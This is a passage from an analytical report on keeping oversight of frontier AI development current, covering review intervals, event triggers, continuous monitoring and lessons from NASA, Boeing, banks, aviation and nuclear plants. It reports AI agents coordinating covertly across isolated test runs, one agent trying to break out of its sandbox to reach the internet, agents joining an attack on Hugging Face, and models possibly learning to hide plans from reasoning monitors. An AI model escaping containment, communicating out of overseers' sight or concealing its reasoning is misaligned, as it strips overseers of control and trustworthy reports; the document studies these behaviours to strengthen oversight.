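Short intervals can also make the work worse. Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026) records that the company once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the extra days had produced better tests, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This reasoning is plausible, even though the company was doubling a deadline it had missed, since finding out everything a model can do takes time. A hurried test that underestimates a model may be worse than a late one, because people will rely on it.

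Anthropic has revised the policy itself much more often than any schedule required. More than a year passed between the first version and the second, but between 24 February and 8 July 2026 the company issued five versions, on average about a month apart. Some of the changes were small, such as version 3.1's clarification of two passages that readers had found unclear. A developer can evidently rewrite its rules every few weeks, so the slow part of a review is probably gathering and judging the evidence.

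### How much changes between reviews

Suppose some measure of capability doubles every *T* months, and reviews are *I* months apart. The measure then grows by a factor of 2^(I/T) between reviews. If it doubles every four months, it doubles three times between yearly reviews, and the model under review is eight times as capable on that measure as the last one reviewed.

The four-month doubling time is an assumption. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models doubles about every six months, which gives lower figures. The last column of the table uses the OpenAI case to show the chance that a scheduled review would have begun in the 46 days between the internal team's sighting of agents on the internet and the start of the break-in at Hugging Face. It assumes the sighting was equally likely to fall at any point in the schedule.

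| Time between reviews | Growth if the measure doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 6 months | Chance of a review beginning within a given 46 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 times | 4 times | 13% |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 2 times | 25% |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.4 times | 50% |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 100% |

Even a quarterly review would have had only a 50 per cent chance of starting in time, and the reviewers would also have had to examine the right records and finish the review. The chance of a quarterly review starting in the 14 days after the June alert would have been about 15 per cent.

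The evidence in a report is also older than the report. Anthropic's Risk Reports describe its models as they were at some point in the 30 days before publication. If the next report appears six months later, readers may by then be relying on information that is seven months old. In that time, a measure that doubles every four months would have grown to about 3.4 times its earlier value. Anthropic's rules for extra reports, described below, should shorten the wait for newer information about some models.

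Models and threats also change between reviews. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly review would cover about three. They also describe how the threat from Anthropic's own users changed within months. In August 2025 the company reported cyberattacks in which people still directed its model closely. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

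Failure modes may not multiply at the same rate. Capability is often measured by the length of task a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. An agent that can handle tasks eight times as long doesn't have eight times as many ways to fail. It may have stopped making some of its predecessor's mistakes and acquired one new habit that matters more than all of them. Capability and failure are somewhat connected, since OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. But the formula estimates how quickly evidence about capability goes out of date, and nobody can use it to work out how many failures a yearly review will miss.

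### Events that should force a review

A trigger is an event, fixed in advance, that requires a review regardless of the schedule. Anthropic's policy has two triggers for reports on individual models. The company must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research. A model still in training may not count as in use, so a message board like OpenAI's could perhaps form without triggering a report.

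Gomez and colleagues propose that auditors return more often after a safety incident, an unexpected gain in capability or the crossing of a danger threshold. Repeated visits would show whether a fix still works after the model has changed. Events of roughly this kind prompted OpenAI's own review in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the urgency of the company's new safeguards to the Hugging Face attack, early evidence about Astra's cyber skills and rapid progress in the company's research. Because that review began after the attack, developers also need triggers that come earlier.

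OpenAI's technical report suggests several events that should prompt a review. A company should review a model again when it changes the conditions in which the model works, even if the model stays the same. In OpenAI's experiments after the attack, models were over a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers use. That result is the company's own and partly preliminary, but it implies that removing those instructions and software for a test can make a familiar model behave very differently. For the same reason, giving agents more time to think should count as a change in conditions.

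A failed escape attempt is another useful trigger for a review. On 8 May, four days before the first message appeared, an OpenAI agent was working on a spreadsheet task it could not complete without internet access. It tried to get online by attacking the package store and failed. OpenAI describes the attempt in its account of the investigation, but nothing suggests that anyone reviewed it at the time. A rule requiring a review after every attempted escape would have given people two months to ask why agents were receiving impossible tasks.

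People should also search old records when someone discovers a new kind of failure. After the attack, OpenAI searched millions of past runs for behaviour like that of the agents involved. It found that models had already learned in training to improvise ways of communicating. Other developers could run the same search on their own records as soon as someone described the behaviour to them.

Somebody has to declare that a trigger has occurred, and that decision can matter as much as the trigger's wording. Anthropic's 30 days begin when the company *determines* that a model poses greater risks, so a slow determination pushes back the deadline. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's risk assessments, and they also approve the plans that would suffer from a delay.

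Anthropic ran into a version of this difficulty in February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research but admitted that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. People can still argue about what "clearly more capable" means, but agreeing on that will usually be easier than agreeing on whether a model could replace a researcher.

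Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is outside management, has also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. A developer could go further by letting any of several people start a review, including a tester or an outside assessor, and requiring a named senior person to sign any decision to close it. Staff would spend more time on false alarms under that rule, but a single optimistic manager could no longer prevent a review.

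Even well-run triggers can miss failures that nobody foresaw, because people write them for failures they can imagine. METR notes that developers base their thresholds on threat models, which are plausible routes from a model to a catastrophe. Google DeepMind, for instance, derives its thresholds from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. The message board at OpenAI would not by itself have crossed a threshold for weapons, cyberattacks or self-improvement.

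Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes other cases that existing triggers would miss. A cyberattack might disable the safety systems of a biological laboratory and so fall into two categories. A model might copy itself out of a company's control but then fail to improve itself, so that nobody knew how serious the situation was. Long conversations with a model might slowly harm vulnerable people without any single event to report.

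Testers see unexpected things every day, so a catch-all trigger for "anything unexpected" would call for a review every day. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while a trigger that is too narrow lets harm build up unnoticed.

### Writing down what must stay true

Mengesha draws on robust decision making, an approach to planning that depends less on guessing the next failure. Planners who act on a prediction tend either to get stuck arguing about it or to trust it too much. In robust decision making, they instead test a plan against hundreds of plausible futures to find the conditions under which it fails. They can then watch for signs (often called signposts) of those conditions and agree beforehand how to respond.

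Applied to the search for AI failures, this means writing down the assumptions that make a system seem safe. A developer running tests like OpenAI's might have listed these:

- Agents in separate runs cannot communicate. A sign that this has failed would be text from one run appearing in another, or files in a shared store that no software needs. In response, staff would pause the runs and call in someone who studies model behaviour.
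- An honest agent can complete every task. A sign of failure would be a task that no model has ever solved. Staff would remove it from the test until someone had checked it.
- The record shows what the agent did. A sign of failure would be a mismatch between the agent's transcript and the computer's own log. Until staff could explain it, they would not rely on other transcripts from that test.

Someone can write the first of these without imagining a message board, just by noticing that the test depends on isolation and asking how they would know if the isolation had failed. The same method would help the hypothetical tester. Her company assumes that each session of the coding agent starts afresh, so a later session that acts on an earlier one's notes is evidence against that assumption, even if the notes are harmless.

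The method still depends on people noticing what they take for granted, and the most dangerous assumptions may seem too obvious to write down. A long list is also hard to maintain. Mengesha points out that live indicators need money, disciplined data collection and skilled analysts, and that without these the work turns into periodic check-ins that give little warning. A company might start by monitoring its signposts continuously and end up reviewing them only once a quarter.

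Mengesha suggests a public "Scenario Response Registry" to make such plans comparable between organisations. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Officials could look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and an organisation that ignored its own trigger might forfeit a bond. Outsiders could then hold a company to specific commitments. The registry is still only a proposal, and companies have reasons to resist it because a published trigger limits what their managers can do under competitive pressure.

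### How likely is the next failure to be new?

A company that logs its incidents and sorts them by kind can roughly estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of incidents. If the company has logged 100 incidents and 12 kinds have occurred exactly once, the estimated chance is 12 per cent.

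The reason is that only the 12 one-off incidents would have been new to the log if they had arrived last, because the other 99 incidents include none of the same kind. It is therefore reasonable to expect about a 12% chance that the next incident will be of a new kind.

The estimate could be useful to a board. A safety lead who claims the company has seen every kind of failure would have trouble explaining a figure of 12 per cent. If the figure falls month after month under the same conditions, the current search method is probably running out of new kinds of failure to find.

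However, the estimate assumes that the next incident comes from the same source as the earlier ones, and conditions at a frontier developer rarely stay the same. Suppose the first 80 incidents in the log involved a chatbot and the last 20 involved an agent the company introduced a month ago, and that 10 of the 12 one-off kinds came from the agent. The estimate from the whole log is still 12 per cent, but half of the agent's incidents were of a kind seen only once, so the chance that its next incident will be of a new kind is closer to 50 per cent. If the company replaces the underlying model, it can't rely on either figure.

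The estimate also assumes that incidents are independent, which is false when agents learn from each other. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If the company logged them as 700 incidents of one familiar kind, the estimate would fall from 12 per cent to 1.5 per cent without any new reason for reassurance. Counting the attack as one incident avoids this, but someone has to decide to count it that way.

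Someone also has to decide what counts as a kind of failure. Cemri and colleagues sort 14 ways that groups of agents fail under three headings. An analyst who classifies incidents by heading will soon have seen all three several times and will estimate that nothing new remains, while one who uses finer categories will find more one-off cases in the same log. Whoever reports the estimate to the board should not be free to change the categories beforehand.

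Finally, the log contains only what people noticed, and the estimate does not measure how bad a new kind of failure would be. A 1 per cent chance of an unfamiliar catastrophe deserves more attention than a 30 per cent chance of an unfamiliar spelling mistake. It is best to treat a high estimate as a warning and a low one as weak reassurance.

### Searching all the time

If fixed dates are too slow and triggers too narrow, a developer can try to search continuously. Auditors in other fields already use software that tests controls as a company operates. According to Gomez and colleagues, this brings problems to light as they arise, and staff no longer have to stop work to collect documents for every audit. It also requires specialist skills, expensive systems and a large store of sensitive data that the company must protect.

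OpenAI wants AI agents to do much of this work. Its technical report argues that showing once that a system is secure is not enough, because people make mistakes and several harmless-looking changes can combine to open a gap. It calls on organisations to have their own agents constantly attack their systems to test invariants, which are properties that should always hold, such as "test machines cannot reach the internet". OpenAI was still building these tools in August 2026. Existing security teams were doing the first assessments while the company worked towards a more autonomous version.

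This kind of search could find unfamiliar routes to a forbidden result, which a checklist can't do. If the tester's company told an agent to carry information from one session to the next by any means available, the agent might well try code comments within hours. But an agent that tests invariants won't discover a harm that nobody has thought to forbid, so somebody first has to decide that sessions should not share information.

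OpenAI's other continuous method is chain-of-thought monitoring, which it aims to extend to every workload where a model has access to tools. It has also promised thresholds for misbehaviour during training, which would determine whether staff contain a problem at once, correct it during the run or fix it before the next one. The monitoring covers broad categories such as deception, sabotage and getting round safeguards. OpenAI has promised audits for failures outside those categories but does not say how often it will carry them out.

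Continuous review can run short of people to respond to alarms. Suppose monitors check 50,000 runs a day and wrongly flag one in a thousand. At half an hour each, the 50 daily false alarms take 25 hours of skilled work. Under OpenAI's rule that staff pause whatever they can't clear within half an hour, a shortage of responders would quickly reduce the number of running experiments. Managers would be tempted to make the monitors less sensitive, and that decision deserves as much scrutiny as a decision to release a model.

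Monitors that read reasoning text also depend on models writing down what they are doing. The models in the July attack did so openly, but newer model designs may make reasoning harder to monitor. If a company penalises models during training for reasoning that a monitor flags, they may also learn to leave a plan out of the text and carry it out anyway.

A weakening monitor is hard to notice because it produces fewer alerts. Suppose staff plant 50 examples of misbehaviour each month, and the monitor catches 45 in March but only 30 in June. If the true rate of misbehaviour hasn't changed, genuine alerts will have fallen by a third, and a manager who looks only at the number of alerts will think the models have improved. These regular tests would reveal the decline, and a fall in the detection rate would be a good trigger for a full review. OpenAI is adding automated checks on whether its controls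 still work, though the public can't yet see any results.

Continuous monitoring is an obvious target when a company wants to cut costs, because it takes extra computing power, as Constantin reports for OpenAI's newest system. Somebody also has to decide which training runs are capable enough to require it, and an important run can still go unmonitored, as happened in July.

### Who answers when an AI system does the searching

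Gomez and colleagues cite a warning that automated auditing can lead to an "infinite regress", in which every tool that checks a system needs another tool to check it. The problem is worse when the checker is similar to the model it checks, since both may have the same blind spots. The checker could also share the model's aims or slip into its point of view. The agents that read transcripts for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack tended to do the latter.

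Anthropic plans something similar on a larger scale. Under its policy, it aims to log all critical work on AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, including its own models. Anthropic also warns in the policy that once AI can automate research, AI may produce much of the analysis behind risk assessments. It recommends that developers then consider the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

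A company can limit the regress, though not eliminate it. It can use a model from a different developer as a second reader, keep the original logs where the searching model can't alter them, and have people read a random sample of the runs that the model classified as harmless. The sample is especially important because people already look at the runs the model flags. If staff find no problems in 200 randomly chosen runs, they can be fairly confident that the model is missing problems in fewer than about 1.5 per cent of the runs it clears. Among 50,000 cleared runs, that could still mean up to about 750 with missed problems, so sampling can expose a poor searcher much more easily than it can show that nothing dangerous got through.

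A company can make an AI system responsible for searching, in the limited sense of giving it the task, but the system can't be accountable because nobody can impose consequences on it the way a board can dismiss an executive or a court can fine a company. The accountable person must be someone who chose the system or had the power to replace it. That person should be able to tell the board which runs the system did not examine, how it performed on planted failures and who last changed its settings.

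An automated searcher might find the notes in the tester's code, rate them as a harmless programming habit and close the case in less than a second. If the rating was wrong, the company could fairly ask whoever set the threshold for closing cases why no person had seen any of the cases below it.

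## Whether oversight lasts: evidence from other industries

OpenAI wrote its 30-minute pause rule, Anthropic gave METR its laptops and six companies signed the White House Accord, all within about three months of the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody has yet seen what happens to such measures after two quiet years, when a rival is ahead and the people who dealt with the attack have moved to other jobs. Older industries have a longer record, and although none is very like AI development, several tightened their oversight after a disaster and then had to maintain it under pressure from deadlines, budgets and customers.

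### How NASA got used to falling foam

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. NASA's design rules did not allow debris from the tank to hit the shuttle. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that foam may have come off on every mission, and that it had come off the same part of the tank on about a tenth of the flights for which pictures existed.

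As shuttles kept landing safely after foam strikes, engineers stopped treating the strikes as a danger to the shuttle and began treating them as damage to repair between flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already named this process the normalisation of deviance, in a 1996 book on Challenger, the shuttle NASA lost in 1986 after years of accepting damage to the rubber seals in its boosters. In her account, people find a reason to tolerate one departure from a rule, then judge the next departure against that one instead of against the rule, without anyone deciding to ignore it.

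In October 2002 foam from the same part of the tank hit one of Atlantis's boosters. Managers had classified earlier losses from that spot as in-flight anomalies, which required a formal resolution, but they did not classify this one that way. Columbia launched two missions later. While it was in orbit, engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing and got none. In effect, managers expected the engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger, when the managers should have had to show that it was safe.

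NASA had a safety office whose staff attended the important meetings but said little. They depended on the shuttle programme for much of their money and information, and the programme was short of people and funds. According to Warwick in FlightGlobal, NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 per cent in the 1990s. ISHN, a trade magazine on industrial safety, wrote that NASA promised to change after Challenger, did so for a time, and then drifted back.

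The board did not expect renewed vigilance to last, so it recommended transferring some powers to an independent technical authority. One board member, Stephen Turcotte, told reporters that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins". Under the proposal, which Spaceflight Now reproduced, only the authority could grant exceptions to technical standards. It would also be responsible for the records of hazards and failure modes, decide what counted as an anomaly, and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or programme costs.

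NASA adopted part of this. Its implementation plan (NASA, 2004) described a new Engineering and Safety Center that was already doing independent tests and reviews across the agency. NASA first gave the technical authority to senior engineers under its chief engineer, then in 2006 moved it into the engineering departments of its field centres. Those departments did not report to the shuttle programme, but the arrangement was looser than the one the board had described.

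Before Discovery's launch in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against flying because they were still worried about foam on the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, openly overruled them and gave his reasons, including that a crew with a damaged shuttle could wait at the space station for rescue. The flight went well. The safety chiefs had spoken up, which was a real improvement on 2003, but their new independence did not give them the power to stop the launch.

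NASA flew 22 shuttle missions after Columbia without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that its reforms worked. It had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 68 per cent.

The power to decide what counts as an anomaly is probably the most useful item on the board's list for AI developers. The hypothetical tester's manager could accept the notes in her agent's code once as a habit, then treat three hundred of them as normal a month later. The responders to OpenAI's June alert may have made a similar mistake. An office with the powers the board proposed for NASA could have overruled the responders' classification without proving an attack was coming.

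The comparison between NASA's foam strikes and AI failures is weak in two ways. Foam strikes broke a written design rule, so an investigator could measure how far NASA had drifted from it, but an unlisted AI failure may break no rule. NASA also took more than twenty years and over a hundred flights to get used to foam. A developer that runs tens of thousands of training exercises at once can see the same oddity thousands of times in a week, and could get used to it far sooner.

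### When Boeing's employees did the regulator's work

At NASA, the people checking the programme depended on it for funding, and Boeing paid the people who checked its aircraft for the government.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had approved the design in March 2017. But Boeing employees had done much of the checking, because US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's staff to do certification work on its behalf.

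The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. It blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by the company's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure first among the five factors the committee identified. Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus, and it had promised one large customer a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

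That promise gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS as nothing new. The committee concluded, as quoted by Good Morning America, that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety in order to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and more pilot training. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about problems that they did not pass on. In a 2016 internal survey that the committee obtained, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

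The regulator was not reliably independent either. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes that FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts. In one case, the experts wanted the rudder cables better protected from debris if an engine burst.

WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* points out that Democratic staff wrote the report, which gives it a political origin. The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, accepted that certification could improve but denied that the system was broken. In Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020), Boeing said it had "learned many hard lessons" and had cooperated fully, but it did not defend its record as Dickson had. Defenders of delegation also argue that the FAA could never hire enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, and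 that the people who designed it know it best.

Congress tightened the rules in December 2020, giving the FAA a say in who did its work at Boeing and forbidding managers to interfere. In 2024 an expert review required by Congress found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not removed opportunities for retaliation, since managers could still influence the pay of employees who acted for the FAA. In 2019 the FAA had taken back the job of issuing final safety certificates for each new 737 MAX. It began returning part of that work to Boeing in September 2025, less than two years after a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight.

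Frontier developers themselves already do most of the checking that the law requires. Under California's SB 53 they assess their own catastrophic risks, and under the European code they decide which risks are acceptable. An internal team set up under the White House Accord could be in much the same position as Boeing's authorised employees, owing a duty to outsiders while being paid by the company. The 2016 survey suggests it would be useful to ask such teams regularly, and anonymously, whether anyone has pressured them, and doing so would cost very little.

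The problem of outdated reviews also arose with MCAS. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful partway through development, but parts of the safety analysis still described the weaker version. The FAA, however, could refuse to certify an aircraft, and after the second crash it grounded every 737 MAX in the country. No American agency has to approve a frontier model before a company trains or releases it. If developers' own checkers failed in the same way, no government office would have routine power to take over the checking.

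### Whether strong risk functions helped banks

NASA and Boeing are single cases that people studied because something went wrong. Banks with stronger and weaker oversight all went through the same crisis, so researchers can compare them.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, collected data on 72 US bank holding companies, which owned 78 per cent of the assets in the US banking system at the end of 2007. They measured the power of each company's risk managers with an index that combined six facts for each year from 1994 to 2009. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. Two concerned the board's risk committee: whether any of its independent directors had experience in finance,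 and whether the committee met more often than average. The researchers used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to set the weights so that they did not have to choose them.

Their main outcome was tail risk, meaning the average loss on a company's shares over its worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. Companies whose risk functions scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had, on average, about 11 per cent lower tail risk and about 42 per cent higher annual share returns in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and earned more on their assets.

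Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the size of these figures, which come from one crisis and do not account for every difference between companies. Companies with strong risk functions at first seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but this link disappeared once the researchers properly controlled for company size. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, however, a higher score in one year was still associated with lower tail risk in the next, even when they compared each company only with itself.

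It is still hard to tell whether the risk managers caused the difference. A cautious board might both avoid dangerous loans and appoint a powerful risk officer, in which case the board's caution, rather than the officer, would explain the safer lending. Comparing a company with itself over time controls for caution that stays constant, but not for a change in caution that affects both lending and appointments. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes could not explain the whole result. They think both explanations are partly true and very difficult to separate.

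Companies that suffered most in Russia's 1998 financial crisis did not strengthen their risk functions any more than other companies did, and they had weaker ones over the following decade, so a painful loss did not guarantee reform. Investors rewarded strong risk functions only during the crisis. In ordinary years, a higher score for the risk function made no difference to share returns, so an executive who wanted to save money on risk managers would have met little resistance from investors.

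The index also shows that a title alone means little. Only 40 per cent of the companies had a chief risk officer in 1994, and all of them had one by 2008, the worst year of the crisis. But even in 2009, the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives at fewer than half of the companies. In about 69 per cent of the yearly observations, no independent director on the risk committee had any financial industry experience.

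Anyone could collect similar facts about a frontier developer, such as its chief risk officer's rank and pay and whether anyone on the board committee has trained a large model. These facts would be more informative than the existence of the post. But nobody could repeat the statistical analysis, because there are only about a dozen frontier developers and no daily market price reflects the risk of their worst failures. The index also leaves out the power to stop work, which matters more for a training run than for a portfolio of loans that a bank can sell or hedge over several months.

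### Learning from failure, and forgetting

The best-known evidence on whether a bad failure teaches an organisation a lasting lesson comes from rocket launches. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again, while past successes taught them little. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, after one year they retained 89 per cent of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from a success.

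If forgetting continued at those rates, half of the knowledge from a failure would be gone in about six years, and half of the knowledge from a success in about eight months. At the rate for failures, NASA would have kept about 14 per cent of what it learned from the loss of Challenger by the time it lost Columbia 17 years later. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody measured what NASA knew.

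The method behind such figures faces a serious objection. Studies usually predict each outcome from the number of past successes and past failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested this method on random data in which nobody could have learned anything, and it still falsely showed strong learning from failure nearly every time.

By definition, every launch an organisation makes after its second failure, up to and including its third, succeeds except the last. Within that stretch, failure therefore always comes after the largest number of successes, so the calculation makes accumulated successes look harmful. To fit the rest of the data, it then has to make past failures look helpful. A second fault in the method makes these false patterns look statistically significant far too often.

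The researchers also tried the usual method on American liver transplants. It suggested that hospitals learned from patients' deaths, but it suggested about twice as much learning when the researchers replaced the real deaths with random ones. When they applied a corrected method to about 111,600 operations, they found no direct evidence of learning. If anything, a patient's risk was about 0.7 percentage points higher, on a base of a little over 1 per cent, when the previous transplant patient had died within a day of the operation. The researchers list Madsen and Desai's study among those that used the faulty method, though they accept that its additional controls may have reduced the problem. People usually place too much confidence in the figures of 89 and 34 per cent.

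Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) studied what organisations do after a failure instead of how often they fail again, so their study does not depend on the same calculation. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* developed a theory from the two shuttle accidents and then tested it on drug companies. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of the 146 companies sampled (33 per cent) had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. Serious errors included those that led to a safety withdrawal or a new boxed warning on the label.

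After an error, drug companies applied for significantly fewer patents, ran more drug tests and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. The researchers read this as a shift of attention from innovation to safety. The shift then faded, and new errors followed. The researchers list staff turnover, reorganisation, new executives, pressure from investors and complacency among the causes. In *Never Again… Until Next Time*, Polidoro calls complacency the most common cause.

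Patents and trials are only rough signs of a company's attention. A firm that has just withdrawn a profitable drug may also file fewer patents because it has less money. But the pattern fits NASA well, and it gives a clear prediction for AI developers. OpenAI's pauses, its new monitoring and the engineers it reportedly moved to security work are typical of the attentive phase. If the theory is right, these efforts will shrink unless something keeps them going.

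Outsiders could check that prediction without waiting for another attack by asking the company each quarter how much computing power it uses for monitoring, how many people do safety work, and how often somebody stopped a run. A steady fall in all of these would be worrying even without incidents. Polidoro told the university that a period without serious errors does not justify giving safety less attention.

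An AI developer's lessons can also become outdated when its models change. A rocket maker's knowledge of a faulty valve stays true for as long as it uses that valve, but what OpenAI learned about the models of July 2026 may be wrong about their successors, however carefully the staff recorded it.

Developers also can't rely on having many failures to learn from. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai recommends studying small failures and near misses instead. Organisations are bad at this. NASA, for example, barely investigated the foam that hit Atlantis, because the shuttle returned safely. Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, found the same difficulty in a computer simulation, where companies that put safety first had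 fewer errors and so learned less from them. Their model contains no new data, so the result mainly shows what the earlier theory implies.

### Getting pilots to report their own mistakes

American aviation has had a system for collecting reports of near misses for fifty years. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made nearly the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

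The FAA set up a reporting scheme the following year, but pilots and controllers were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over as a neutral go-between, and the scheme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA pays for it, but NASA staff, who cannot punish anyone, read the reports, remove identifying details, and send out alerts about hazards.

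Reporting also gives pilots some protection from penalties. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA may still record a violation but will generally not fine her or suspend her licence. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot can't use it if the FAA has found her in violation within the past five years. The system has collected about two million reports. They can show that a hazard exists, but not how common it is, because nobody knows what share of pilots report.

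Something similar for AI would suit the hypothetical tester, who has an odd observation but no evidence of danger or lawbreaking. She could send it to a neutral body and be protected for doing so, without first having to decide how serious it was. METR's proposed incident logs would include events like hers, but companies would maintain them, and an employee who distrusted her manager would want another way to report.

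The main obstacle to an AI version of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is keeping reports anonymous. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so NASA can describe an event without revealing who was involved. If a report describes AI agents leaving notes in an unusual internal tool, anyone in the industry might guess which of a few companies it came from, and colleagues might guess who wrote it. AI reports would also contain trade secrets far more often than pilots' reports do. And a developer has more to fear than a fine, since California's attorney general is using OpenAI's own count of incidents against the company. ASRS protects the individual who reports, and the designers of an AI version would probably need to decide separately what protection, if any, the company should get.

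### How nuclear plants inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants saw that another accident at any plant could shut them all down. The political scientist Joseph Rees later described the companies as "hostages of each other". They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979.

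INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes staff on loan from other companies' plants, who run similar equipment and are hard to fool. The team watches people work for a couple of weeks, and INPO then grades the plant. INPO does not publish its findings, which makes plant staff more willing to talk. But the chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting, and a poor one embarrasses them in front of people whose opinion they value. A poor grade can also cost money, because the industry's shared insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

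The best-known test came at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had complained to its owner about poor management for years, with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's managers were an embarrassment to the industry, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure forced them out, but only after the regulator had used its legal power to shut the plant.

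Peer review also did not prevent a near disaster at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football almost through the reactor's steel lid. The regulator had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001, but it let the owner wait until a planned shutdown in February. The regulator's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the company the cost had strongly influenced that decision. Commercial pressure can therefore weaken independent oversight even in an industry with expert peer reviewers, a legal regulator and people who vividly remember what can go wrong.

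AI developers are also exposed to each other's failures to some extent, since what one company's agents do can lead to subpoenas and new laws for all of them. Engineers from a rival would know where to look for problems, and would be harder to satisfy with a tidy presentation than a generalist auditor. But the power companies served different regions and mostly did not compete for customers, while AI developers do. Anthropic is very unlikely to let OpenAI's researchers spend two weeks watching it train its next model. Reviewers might have to leave their employers permanently, or come from an independent body such as METR that already works with several companies. Competition authorities would also want to know what rivals discussed when they met to evaluate one another.

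The incentive from insurance would be harder to copy for AI. Insurers can price a reactor accident very roughly because plants are similar and have run for decades, but they have almost no evidence for pricing a failure that no AI model has yet shown.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

The AI industry's own record of sustaining oversight is short and not encouraging. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It aimed to do this within four years and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised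 computing power.

Other changes followed, and the table lists the main ones in public view.

| When | What changed at OpenAI | What happened to the people or the work |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | It dissolves the Superalignment team | Remaining staff join other research teams |
| October 2024 | It dissolves the AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and society were prepared for very capable AI | The team's leader leaves and others move elsewhere |
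| February 2026 | It dissolves the Mission Alignment team, formed in 2024 | The leader becomes chief futurist and has since left |
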